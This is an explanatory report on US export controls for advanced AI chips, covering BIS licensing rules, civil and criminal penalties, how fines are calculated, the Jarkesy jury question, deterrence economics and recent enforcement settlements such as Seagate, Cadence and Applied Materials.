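# Penalties, Time Limits and End-Use Declarations in US Export Controls on AI Chips

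## What the law forbids and who enforces it

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted foreign sales of the most powerful AI chips, which companies use to train and run large AI models. Sending such a chip to China, alone or inside a server, requires a licence from the US government. Shipping without one can bring a fine, a ban on dealing in goods under US control, or prison. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* reports that prosecutors have since charged several groups of traders with moving chips to China through third countries under false paperwork. Whether the law can stop that trade depends largely on how big the fines are, how long the government has to bring a case, and how far a seller can rely on a buyer's signed statement about where the goods will go.

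### The statute, the regulations and the two agencies

The controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which became law on 13 August 2018 as part of a defence authorisation act. It covers dual-use goods, meaning civilian products with military uses, and lets the Commerce Department list sensitive items and forbid their shipment without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce agency, writes the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). It also decides on licence applications with other agencies and brings civil cases. ECRA exempts BIS from the usual duty to consult the public before changing a rule, which helps explain why the chip rules have changed so often and at such short notice.

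The Justice Department handles criminal cases. The department and BIS often investigate the same company in parallel, according to Morrison Foerster, and a case may start from an inspection abroad, cargo held at a port, or a whistleblower. BIS's budget for enforcement and technology protection rose by $44 million for fiscal 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The agency has asked for a further $215 million for 2027, enough to more than double its enforcement team.

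The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* defines the three kinds of activity that the regulations cover. An export is a shipment out of the United States. A reexport is a shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within a single foreign country, even if the item doesn't move. Goods that pass through other countries on their way to China count as an export to China, so a server shipped from California to Kuala Lumpur but bound for Shenzhen is an export to China from the first leg.

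Most goods under the EAR need no licence for most destinations. Whether an item needs one depends on what it is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. BIS sorts sensitive items into numbered classes on its Commerce Control List. Advanced AI chips fall mainly under class 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090.

### How AI chips came under control

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the first AI chip controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, computers built around them, and supercomputer projects in China. A year later, BIS amended those controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and extended them to more products and countries. The rules also came to depend on who owns the buyer, as well as where the chips are sent. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Country Group D:5 (countries under a US arms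 embargo, including China) needs a licence for these chips even if it takes delivery in Singapore or Frankfurt.

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have divided all countries into three tiers. Exports to the top tier would have been exempt from licensing, license applications for the middle tier would likely have been approved, and those for the bottom tier, which included China, would likely have been refused. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not remove it from the regulations until November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), which removed the rule, also records that the agency never enforced it.

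The long interval caused confusion about which rules applied. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that Nvidia's Blackwell chips and AMD's MI350x need a licence whenever the buyer's ultimate parent is in China, wherever the buyer itself is located. Trump officials disputed that there had ever been a loophole. The confusion can affect punishment, because an unclear rule makes it harder to prove that a defendant knew he was breaking it.

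In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security loosened the rules for one class of chip. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider some applications to export these chips to China on their merits instead of starting from a presumption of denial. A chip qualifies if its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second and its "total processing performance" is below 21,000. Total processing performance is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operations. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips do not.

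| Transaction in controlled AI chips | How BIS reviews the application |
|---|---|
| H200-class or weaker, exported from the US to a user in China or Macau | Case by case, if the exporter makes the required certifications |
| The same chips, shipped to China or Macau from a third country | Presumption of denial |
| The same chips, for a Chinese-owned company outside China | Presumption of denial |
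| Stronger chips, such as Blackwell, for China or a Chinese-owned company | Presumption of denial |

The exporter must certify, among other things, that sales to China and Macau will not exceed half of the product's US sales, that American customers will face no delay, and that the Chinese recipient will screen its own remote users. An independent American laboratory must also test samples from each shipment inside the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips must enter the United States for testing before going to China, and they incur a 25 per cent tariff on entry.

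BIS has approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, against applications for 3.4 million, according to records that a House committee released in November 2026, reported in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping. Beijing restricts the imports, and around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting entry to the mainland. At the end of 2026, then, H200s can be sold lawfully to China under licence, though few are being delivered, and a buyer of Blackwell chips has almost no prospect of a licence.

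The November 2026 rule calls AI chips "advanced SI semiconductors" because Executive Order 14434 replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI. The new term does not imply that the technology surpasses human ability.

### Why the rules apply abroad, and where they run out

US jurisdiction over an item continues through later sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security claims authority over everything physically in the United States and every US-origin item anywhere. It also claims authority over foreign-made goods if controlled US content generally exceeds 25 per cent of their value, or 10 per cent for goods going to the most heavily sanctioned countries. For some items, any amount of controlled US content is enough.

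The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to chips made abroad, including those made in Taiwan. To be covered, a chip must belong to a listed class such as 3A090. It must also be the direct product of specified US technology or software, or come from a plant in which some essential piece of equipment is itself such a product. Practically every leading AI chip qualifies, because advanced chip plants depend on American tools and design software. The last condition is destination, which for advanced computing items is "any location worldwide". The November 2026 rule kept that scope, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). A Malaysian company that sells a Taiwanese-made server to a Chinese company can thus break US law without any American taking part.

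Enforcing the law against that Malaysian company is harder. ECRA authorises BIS to investigate abroad, to check a buyer before granting a licence and to inspect goods after delivery. But BIS regulations require its officers to act with "due care" in another country's jurisdiction and, as far as possible, in line with local law. A US agent has no general right to enter a foreign data centre. US law also does not displace local law, so a company that complies with one may still breach the other.

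Washington can withhold future goods. *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, explains that when BIS introduced the chip controls in 2022, it said it might tighten restrictions on companies whose governments block its inspections. That threat matters much more to a firm that will need American technology next year than to a shell company set up for a single shipment.

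### What the government must prove

The civil penalty is the easiest sanction for the government to impose. BIS imposes it in an administrative case, up to a fixed sum per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For most violations, the agency does not have to show intent to break the law. Applied Materials, a maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million over unlicensed reexports. According to BIS, the company's compliance staff had "incorrectly" applied a test from customs law that does not appear in the EAR. The company still received the statutory maximum penalty, as Miller & Chevalier note.

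Some violations do depend on what the company knew. Certain licence requirements apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of a forbidden user or use, and a separate prohibition bars anyone from going ahead with a transaction knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to. The EAR's definition of knowledge, which Export Law Blog quotes in full, includes both positive knowledge that a circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". BIS may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of facts. A seller who suspects that a customer is a front and deliberately avoids asking may therefore have knowledge in the legal sense.

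The definition has been in the EAR since 1996, but BIS has only recently relied on the weakest form of knowledge it covers. In July 2025 the chip-design software company Cadence settled over exports to a Chinese customer that was an alias of a military university on the Entity List, BIS's list of restricted foreign parties. The civil case was based on what Cadence had "reason to know". Carlson (2025) calls this an escalation in *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties*. Because Cadence settled, no judge had to decide how many warning signs amount to a high probability. The definition also leaves open when a company, as opposed to one of its employees, knows something.

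Knowledge here means knowledge of the facts. The German engineering group Bosch paid about $36 million in June 2026 over sensors and software for the Chinese company Huawei. BIS found that Bosch knew who the end user was. It also found that Bosch's small export-control team lacked the expertise to deal with the rule requiring a licence, but ignorance of the rule was no defence to the civil charge.

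To convict someone of a crime, the Justice Department must also prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant acted wilfully, which broadly means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine per violation.

A denial order bars a person from taking part in any transaction subject to the EAR, and bars everyone else from dealing with that person in such a transaction. According to *Penalties*, by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), what the agency must show depends on the kind of order. BIS can impose a denial order as part of the outcome of a civil case. It can also issue a temporary order to prevent an imminent or continuing violation, without first hearing the other side. A temporary order lasts up to 180 days and can be renewed. After a conviction for certain crimes, including export offences, smuggling and false statements,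 the Commerce Department can deny export privileges for up to ten years without having to prove wrongdoing again.

### A lawful sale, from designer to data centre

Suppose that in December 2026 a German data-centre company with a German parent orders servers from an American manufacturer through a German distributor.

The chip designer, such as Nvidia, has its chips made by a foundry in Taiwan and packaged by a specialist firm, and checks begin with these two companies. Since January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) has required both to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can rebut the presumption, for example because BIS has approved the designer. In this sale, the designer openly classifies its product under 3A090, so the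 presumption is not in dispute.

A server maker buying chips may ask its supplier for a certificate, signed by an official or designated employee, stating that the product would be subject to the EAR in given circumstances. BIS publishes a model certificate. The certificate is optional, and BIS considers it only one step in a company's due diligence.

The most important document is the end-use declaration, signed by the data-centre company at the end of the supply chain. It states who will use the servers, where and for what, and the distributor passes it up to the server maker. The distributor also signs a purchase contract, in which a careful server maker includes audit rights and a duty to cooperate with US inspections. The server maker, as exporter, then files an electronic record of the shipment with the US government, naming the data centre as ultimate consignee.

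This sale needs no licence. Germany is not a restricted destination, and the buyer has no Chinese parent and is not on the Entity List. The buyer also will not rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, which would require a licence under the November 2026 rule. The exporter can look up Germany's status and screen the buyer's name against the Entity List, but it relies on the buyer's disclosures and its own inquiries for ownership and use. In a licensed sale to China, BIS would rule on the application before anything shipped. Here the exporter decides alone whether a licence is needed, and it may be liable for a civil penalty if it is wrong.

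## The civil penalty ceiling and how a fine is set

For a large order of AI chips, the legal maximum for a civil fine is far higher than the dollar figure that summaries of the law usually give. The fixed sum in ECRA's penalty clause (50 U.S.C. 4819(c)) is $300,000. With F for that sum and V for the transaction value, the limit on a fine by the Bureau of Industry and Security is:

maximum fine per violation = the greater of F and 2 × V

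A separate law requires agencies to raise fixed penalties each year in line with consumer prices. The fixed amount in the civil penalty ceiling, originally $300,000, was $364,992 in 2024 and has been $374,474 since 15 January 2025, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

F did not rise in 2026 because the law ties each year's increase to the consumer price index for the previous October, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics could not produce one for October 2025 during the federal government shutdown. Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget, concluded in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* (2026, M-26-11) that the law permits no other method of calculation and that improvising one would invite lawsuits. He told agencies to keep their 2025 amounts. Baker McKenzie (2026) lists Commerce's export control penalties among those frozen. The freeze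 affects only F, because the other part of the formula rises with the price of the goods rather than with the index.

The maximum civil penalty is $374,474 for transactions worth up to $187,237, and twice the transaction value for larger ones. The prices in this table are illustrative.

| Violation | Transaction value | Twice the value | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to keep a required record, with no sale behind it | None | None | $374,474 |
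| Unlicensed export of a cheap part | $2,000 | $4,000 | $374,474 |
| Unlicensed export of one AI server | $300,000 | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Unlicensed export of a bulk order | $100 million | $200 million | $200 million |

The fixed sum therefore gives BIS a serious penalty for violations that involve little or no money, such as lying to an investigator or failing to keep a file. It allows a fine of 187 times the price of the cheap part. It is irrelevant to the $100 million bulk order, because $374,474 is less than half of one per cent of that sale and the ceiling is 534 times that amount.

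A chip exporter can owe more than $374,474. Readers may mistake that figure for the maximum because common summaries, such as the table of 2025 penalties by Goetz (2025) of the law firm Crowell & Moring, give only the fixed sum for Commerce's export rules. The figure is also a limit per violation, so the total for a case with several violations can exceed it even if every shipment is small.

### What counts as the value

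In large cases, the penalty ceiling is a multiple of the transaction value, V. BIS's *Guidance on Charging and Penalty Determinations in Settlement of Administrative Enforcement Cases* defines transaction value as the dollar value shown by invoices, bills of lading, customs declarations, export filings or similar documents. If those don't establish a value, officials may use the market value of the goods or the violator's economic benefit.

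For leased goods, V is generally the value of the lease. Suppose a company leases out a $300,000 server for $50,000 and the customer takes it to China. V would be $50,000, and the ceiling would be the fixed sum instead of the $600,000 that would apply if the company had sold the server. V is the price of the deal and does not include the chips' value to a Chinese military laboratory, but officials can consider the harm from such use when they choose a fine below the ceiling.

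### Ceilings under neighbouring statutes

Two other US statutes use the same formula with different fixed amounts. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most US economic sanctions, the ceiling is the greater of $377,700 and twice the transaction value, according to Gibson Dunn's *2025 Sanctions and Export Enforcement Trends* (2025). For arms exports, which the State Department regulates, Goetz gives the greater of $1,271,078 and twice the transaction value. The freeze on inflation adjustments applies to these amounts too.

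| Regime | Fixed sum | Value at which the multiple takes over | Ceiling on a $100 million sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use exports (ECRA) | $374,474 | $187,237 | $200 million |
| Sanctions (emergency powers act) | $377,700 | $188,850 | $200 million |
| Arms exports | $1,271,078 | $635,539 | $200 million |

For a small violation, arms exporters face a civil penalty ceiling more than three times as high. On any sale above about $636,000, the ceiling is the same under all three regimes, so treating AI chips as weapons would not change the civil ceiling on bulk sales. Raising it would require a larger multiple of the sale's value. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) notes that members of Congress have introduced bills to increase the fines.

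### Counting violations

The ceiling applies "for each violation", and ECRA defines violations broadly. They include shipping without a licence, causing or aiding someone else's violation, attempting or conspiring to commit one, and knowingly financing, forwarding or storing the goods involved. Making a false statement on an export document and failing to keep required records are also separate violations. Each person is liable for their own violations, so an exporter, a distributor and a freight forwarder who knowingly move the same server to China can each be fined up to twice its value.

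One shipment can also produce several charges against one company. In an example from BIS, an exporter misclassifies an item by mistake and ships it without the required licence, which is one violation. The electronic filing then gives the wrong classification, a second violation, and wrongly states that no licence is needed, a third. If BIS treats the sale as the basis of all three, the combined ceiling is six times the sale's value.

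If a company settles before the case goes to a judge, BIS generally charges only the most serious violation per transaction. If talks fail, BIS reserves the right to bring every available charge. A company deciding whether to fight therefore has to compare a settlement based on one charge per transaction with a hearing on perhaps three.

Dividing an order into smaller shipments doesn't lower the total ceiling, and can raise it. If a $100 million order goes out in 400 shipments of $250,000, each has a ceiling of $500,000, twice its value. The total is $200 million, the same as for a single shipment. If the order goes out in 1,000 shipments of $100,000, each is small enough that the fixed ceiling of $374,474 applies, and the total is about $374 million. A smuggler may still prefer small shipments because they attract less notice.

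In a January 2026 settlement, for example, the German engineering company Exyte agreed to pay $1.5 million for "causing" 13 violations, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Imposes Administrative Penalty on German Company* (2026). Each violation was a transfer by a third party, inside China, to a party on the Entity List. Crowell & Moring put the value of the goods at about $2.8 million. The combined ceiling was therefore at least $5.6 million, twice that value, and would have been higher if any transfer was worth less than $187,237, because the fixed maximum would have applied to that transfer. Exyte paid a little over half the value of the goods and at most 27 per cent of what the law allowed.

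### From the ceiling to a fine

The Office of Export Enforcement, which investigates violations for BIS, follows the penalty guidelines in Supplement No. 1 to Part 766 of the EAR to choose a figure below the ceiling. The guidelines apply to settlements. They do not entitle companies to a particular offer or limit what BIS may seek before a judge.

BIS rewrote its penalty guidelines in September 2024, and that version was still in force in August 2026. Before that rewrite, the mistaken belief in a low cap was nearly correct for ordinary settlements. BIS's *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024) explains that the old guidelines capped the starting figure for a penalty at $250,000 in cases that officials did not consider "egregious", and at $125,000 if the company had reported itself. The penalty for a company that reported a non-egregious violation on a $100 million sale therefore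 started at no more than $125,000. Under the new guidelines, it can start as high as $50 million. BIS said the old caps gave companies too little reason to invest in compliance.

Officials first decide whether a fine is warranted. They can close the case or send a warning letter. If a violation is more serious but not egregious, and did no serious harm to national security, they can impose a denial order and suspend it while the company trains its staff and improves its controls. They can also refer the case to the Justice Department, with or without seeking a fine of their own.

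If they do want a fine, the director of the office decides whether the case is egregious. Three considerations carry most weight:

- whether the company acted wilfully or recklessly, including whether it hid what it did
- how much its managers knew or had reason to know
- how much harm the violation did, or could have done, to the purposes of the controls

The third consideration counts heavily against anyone who diverts advanced chips, because under the guidelines it includes the sensitivity of the item and the licensing policy for the sale. For Blackwell chips, that policy is a presumption of denial.

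Officials then ask whether the company made a voluntary self-disclosure. A company disclosing a significant violation must notify BIS as soon as possible after discovering it, and has 180 days from that notice to submit a full account unless BIS grants an extension. Missing the deadline isn't a further violation, but it can reduce or eliminate the credit for disclosing. For minor errors a short report is enough, and BIS generally resolves those cases within 60 days.

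The answers to these two questions determine the base penalty. The table shows the rule and its result for a $10 million sale, for which the statutory maximum is $20 million.

| | Not egregious | Egregious |
|---|---|---|
| Company disclosed it | Up to half the transaction value: $5 million | Up to half the statutory maximum: $10 million |
| BIS found out another way | Up to the transaction value: $10 million | Up to the statutory maximum: $20 million |

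Every entry is an upper limit, so officials who have answered both questions can still start anywhere from zero to the figure shown. The fixed sum appears only in the egregious column, so the base penalty for an ordinary violation involving a $2,000 part is at most $2,000, although the law would permit $374,474.

Officials then raise or lower the base penalty. Deliberately not disclosing a significant violation counts against a company. Its size, experience, past record and compliance programme can count either way. Prompt corrective action, exceptional cooperation and evidence that BIS would probably have granted a licence all reduce the fine. The last of these might help an exporter who sent H200s directly to an ordinary Chinese customer in 2026 without applying, since BIS reviews such applications case by case, but it would do little for a seller of Blackwell chips.

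The old guidelines attached percentages to some of these factors, such as a reduction of up to 25 per cent for a first violation. BIS removed the percentages because companies were treating them as entitlements. The change lets officials fit the fine to the facts but makes it somewhat less predictable, and two lawyers who agree on every fact of a case could now reach very different estimates. The final fine can exceed the base penalty but not the statutory maximum.

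The 2024 changes also altered a company's incentive to disclose a violation. Suppose a company discovers an ordinary violation and cares only about the expected fine. Its base penalty is at most half of V if it reports the violation, and at most V if it stays silent and BIS finds out. Assuming fines are set at these limits, silence carries the lower expected fine whenever the chance of detection is below one half. BIS has made silence riskier by treating it as an aggravating factor, and it deleted a note saying that failure to disclose does not amount to concealment. If silence made the case egregious, the limit would be 2V, and reporting would carry the lower expected fine once the chance of detection passed one quarter. The calculation leaves out criminal charges and the cost of an investigation, but it shows why the discount for disclosure is worth little to a company that expects never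 to be caught.

### A worked example

Suppose an American manufacturer sells 40 servers with Blackwell chips, at $250,000 each, to a reseller in Malaysia. Before the shipment, the manufacturer's sales director learns that the reseller owns no data centre and has a customer in China, but he tells his staff to file the export as needing no licence. The reseller sends the servers to Shenzhen. Customs officers find them at a port, and BIS opens a case.

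The transaction value is $10 million, so the ceiling is $20 million per violation. BIS could allege both an unlicensed export and a false statement in the filing, and the combined ceiling would be $40 million if it bases both on the sale. In a settlement, it would generally charge only the export.

The case is probably egregious, because a senior manager knew the facts and BIS would have refused a licence. The company did not disclose the violation, so the base penalty can be up to $20 million. If officials set it at $16 million, then take off a quarter because the company has since dismissed the director, handed over its overseas records and rebuilt its customer screening, the fine is $12 million. The $16 million and the one-quarter reduction are invented for this example, since the guidelines contain no percentages.

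Officials may also suspend part of the fine during probation. They consider whether the company can afford to pay and whether a suspended sum would still deter it. If they suspend $2 million for two years, the manufacturer pays $10 million at once and owes the rest only if it breaks the terms. Those terms can include outside audits and staff training. Applied Materials accepted two annual audits along with its fine, according to Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape*.

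If the manufacturer had discovered the diversion and reported it first, the base penalty would have been capped at $10 million, and the same percentages would have produced a fine of $6 million. If its staff had also been merely careless, the case would not have been egregious and the fine would have been $3 million. The same sale can therefore lead to a fine of $3 million or $12 million, depending on two judgements that the Office of Export Enforcement makes itself.

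### From charging letter to final order

A case usually begins with a proposed charging letter, which sets out the violations that BIS intends to allege and opens settlement talks. BIS sent Exyte such a letter and later issued an order resolving the case, according to The Volkov Law Group's *BIS Imposes $1.5 Million Penalty on Exyte* (2026). The Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement, advised by an internal review board, must approve any settlement. Once he signs the order, neither side can appeal or reopen the case.

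If talks fail, BIS formally issues the charging letter and files a copy with an administrative law judge, an official who hears cases within the executive branch. Filing stops the limitations period from running. BIS's *Administrative Enforcement Proceedings* gives the company 30 days to answer. The answer must address each allegation, because any allegation the company does not deny counts as admitted. The company must also request a hearing in writing with its answer, or it normally loses the right to one. If it doesn't answer, the judge must accept the facts as BIS alleged them.

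Both sides can demand documents and question witnesses under oath before the hearing, which normally takes place in Washington. The hearing has no jury, and the rules of evidence used in ordinary courts do not apply. If the case involves classified material, the judge can have BIS prepare an unclassified summary for the company.

The judge then recommends a decision to the Under Secretary of Commerce for Industry and Security, who heads BIS, the agency that brought the charges. The Under Secretary makes the final decision and has 30 days to affirm, modify or vacate the recommendation, ordinarily on the written record alone. The process should take no more than a year from the company's answer, though the judge can extend that limit. After the final decision, the company can seek review in a federal district court, and the government can go to court to collect the fine.

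A company that settles avoids the extra charges. It also avoids publicity while the case is pending, because BIS makes formal charging letters public when it files them. BIS warns that settlements reached after litigation begins will usually cost more than the guidelines indicate.

### Whether *Jarkesy* threatens these fines

The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees a jury in "suits at common law", the kinds of claim that English courts traditionally tried before juries, such as fraud. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could not impose fines for securities fraud through in-house proceedings. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the antifraud rules "replicate common law claims", as quoted in Legal Theory Blog's *Mazzone on Waiver of the Seventh Amendment After SEC v. Jarkesy* (2026).

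BIS's procedure has the features that troubled the Court. One agency official hears the case, another decides it, and the company may owe millions of dollars without a jury trial. But the charges differ from securities fraud, because the common law had no claim for exporting a computer without a licence. *Jarkesy* also preserved an exception for "public rights", disputes that Congress may assign to agencies without a jury, and the Court's examples included immigration and customs duties. National security export controls look much closer to those subjects than to securities fraud. The argument for proceeding without a jury is weaker when the charge is making false statements, which resembles fraud, and chip diversion cases often involve false paperwork.

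The Supreme Court returned to the subject on 4 June 2026 in *FCC v. AT&T*, decided 8 to 1. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had issued more than $100 million in penalty orders against AT&T and Verizon over customers' location data. One federal appeals court had thrown out an order for lack of a jury, and Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with FCC power in forfeiture process* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court reversed that decision. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) calls the ruling a significant sequel to *Jarkesy*.

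The decision helps BIS less than the result suggests, because the FCC won on the ground that its orders do not oblige anyone to pay. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026) explains that an agency may assess a penalty without a jury if the duty to pay arises only after a new trial before a jury. Notice & Comment's *Finding Jarkesy's Limit* (2026) points out that the Court relied partly on an explicit right to that trial in the FCC's statute. ECRA's penalty section contains no such right. It requires an agency hearing, and BIS's regulations treat the Under Secretary's order as a final decision that the government can enforce. Unless a court let the company contest the facts again before a jury when the government sought to collect, BIS would have to rely on the public rights exception or on the absence of a common-law equivalent.

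Law360's *Del. High Court Says Jarkesy Doesn't Extend To State Cases* reports that the Delaware Supreme Court declined to apply *Jarkesy* to a securities fraud case that began in a state agency, finding no similar common-law claim that required a jury. The ruling gives BIS, a federal agency, only slight support because the Seventh Amendment does not bind the states in civil cases.

Fines for unlicensed exports will probably survive a challenge, while fines for false statements are more vulnerable. Few companies are likely to bring a challenge. Those that settle give up their hearing, and American courts have long allowed parties to waive a jury trial as part of a deal. The constitutional argument is still useful in negotiations, because a company that can credibly threaten years of litigation may obtain a smaller fine. It is much less useful against a denial order, because *Jarkesy* depended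 on the SEC seeking money, and a denial order cuts a company off from American technology without requiring it to pay anything.

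## Whether the fines are large enough to deter

A maximum fine of twice the transaction value deters a seller only if the seller thinks BIS may find out. Economists usually analyse the decision to break a rule with a model from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), in which a person compares the gain from an offence with the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it. In this model, a large fine that few violators pay can deter less than a modest fine that most of them pay.

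### When a violation pays

Suppose an unlawful sale earns the seller an extra profit of g times the transaction value V, compared with obeying the law. With probability p, BIS discovers the sale and fines the seller m times V. If the seller keeps the profit either way and cares only about the average result, then

expected gain from the violation = gV − pmV

A violation is profitable on average unless the probability of being fined (p) exceeds g/m, where g is the gain as a share of the sale's value and m is the fine as a multiple of that value. The value of the sale (V) doesn't affect this threshold because the fine grows in proportion to it, so a $100 million order is no more tempting per dollar than a single $250,000 server.

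The table gives the break-even value of p for two hypothetical levels of profit. A multiple of 2 is the current legal maximum, and bills before Congress propose 4.

| Extra profit, as a share of V | Break-even chance of a fine, m = 2 | Break-even chance of a fine, m = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 12.5% |

A seller who makes a 10 per cent gain on a $10 million order earns $1 million and risks a $20 million fine. If BIS fines more than one such sale in 20, the trade loses money on average. If the gain is 50 per cent, BIS has to fine more than one sale in four to make the trade unprofitable.

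Smugglers may earn close to the higher figure. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that racks of Nvidia's B200 chips were selling in China for about 50 per cent more than similar products in the United States. A reseller who bought at the American price would gain 50 per cent, less the cost of freight, false papers and middlemen. If BIS could prove the Chinese price and based the fine on it, the gain would be a third of V and the break-even chance about 17 per cent.

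The server maker at the start of the chain usually has a thinner margin. If it could have sold the same server to a lawful customer, its extra profit from the violation is close to zero. The same fine, with the same chance of being imposed, should therefore deter a server maker much more than a smuggler.

Nobody knows p, the probability that a violator is punished, because BIS can count the violators it punishes but not the ones it misses. The model therefore gives the conditions under which fines would deter, but not whether those conditions hold.

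### What the model leaves out

Deterrence depends on the multiple a violator expects to pay, and most companies settle. Under BIS's guidelines, the base penalty for an ordinary violation that the company did not report is at most V, which makes m equal to 1 and doubles the break-even chances to 10 per cent and 50 per cent. If prosecutors also took the full sale price through forfeiture, on top of the maximum civil fine, m would be 3 and the break-even chances would fall to about 3 per cent and 17 per cent.

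A shell company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose one with $200,000 in the bank moves $10 million of servers, and its owners have already withdrawn a $1 million profit. Even if a fine is certain, it costs them $200,000, whether BIS sets it at $20 million or $40 million. Prison and the loss of supply matter much more to such owners. A higher maximum fine could still affect them indirectly, because it gives the solvent companies that sell to them a stronger reason to find out who they are.

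An established company has more to fear from losing its right to export than from a fine. Applied Materials earned about 90 per cent of its revenue abroad, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*. Its settlement includes a three-year denial order, which BIS suspended but can activate if the company fails to pay or to complete its audits. The threat is somewhat weaker than it looks, because banning a leading American equipment maker from exporting would also hurt its American suppliers and lawful customers.

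Damage to reputation is harder to estimate. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Karpoff, Lee and Martin studied 585 companies that the Securities and Exchange Commission had pursued for misstating their accounts. They estimated that lost business and higher financing costs cost these companies more than 7.5 times their legal penalties. But when Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly studied polluters in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), they found that companies' market value fell by about the size of their legal penalties, leaving little sign of a separate reputational loss. Illegal exports seem closer to pollution, which mostly harms outsiders, than to false accounting, which harms a company's own investors. Deterrence therefore probably depends mostly on the official penalty.

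### Three large settlements

The biggest recent corporate cases did not involve AI chips, but they show what BIS asks of large technology companies.

| | Seagate (2023) | Cadence (2025) | Applied Materials (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods | Hard drives | Chip-design tools | Chip-making equipment |
| Customer | Huawei | Chinese military university | SMIC, a Chinese chip foundry |
| Violations | 429 | 61 | 56 |
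| Value of goods | $1.105 billion | $45.3 million (56 of the violations) | $126.3 million |
| BIS penalty | $300 million | $95.3 million | $252.5 million |
| Penalty as a multiple of value | 0.27 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Penalty as a share of annual revenue | 2.8% (fiscal 2021) | 2.1% (2024) | 1.0% (fiscal 2022) |

The ratio of a fine to revenue indicates whether the fine threatens the company. Comparing the fine with the value of the goods and, where possible, with the profit is a better way to judge whether the violation was worthwhile.

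Seagate's $300 million fine is the largest BIS has imposed in a standalone case. In August 2020 BIS extended its controls on Huawei to certain goods made abroad with American technology. The two other hard drive makers stopped selling to Huawei, but Seagate continued, became Huawei's sole supplier and signed a three-year cooperation agreement with it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate Technology LLC* (2023). Seagate supplied about 7.4 million drives in a little over 13 months, and in 2021 it authorised more than $1 billion in credit to Huawei.

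BIS put Seagate's $300 million fine at more than twice its estimate of the company's net profit on the sales, so the estimated profit was below $150 million, or under 14 per cent of the value of the drives. Even if Seagate had foreseen a fine of that size, it could have expected to profit from the sales as long as the chance of being fined was below a break-even point, which was itself under 50 per cent. With the legal maximum fine of about $2.2 billion, the break-even point would have been under 7 per cent.

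The payment terms softened the penalty further. Seagate told investors it would pay $15 million a quarter for five years, which was worth about $264 million at the outset, assuming an annual interest rate of 5 per cent. Still, the settlement came at a bad time for Seagate. Its revenue fell from $11.66 billion to $7.38 billion in fiscal 2023, and StorageNewsletter's *Seagate* (2023) gives a net loss of $529 million for that year. The fine accounted for more than half of the loss and equalled 4.1 per cent of revenue.

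Cadence paid much less than the total of its headline penalties. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* imposed $95.3 million. In the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025), the company accepted another $117.8 million, made up of a $72.5 million fine and a $45.3 million forfeiture. The two penalties total about $213 million, but BIS agreed to credit half of its penalty once Cadence had paid the criminal one, and prosecutors credited $24.8 million of what Cadence paid BIS. The net cost was about $140.6 million, which is 3.1 times the value of the sales to the university and about 3 per cent of the $4.64 billion in revenue that Cadence reported for 2024.

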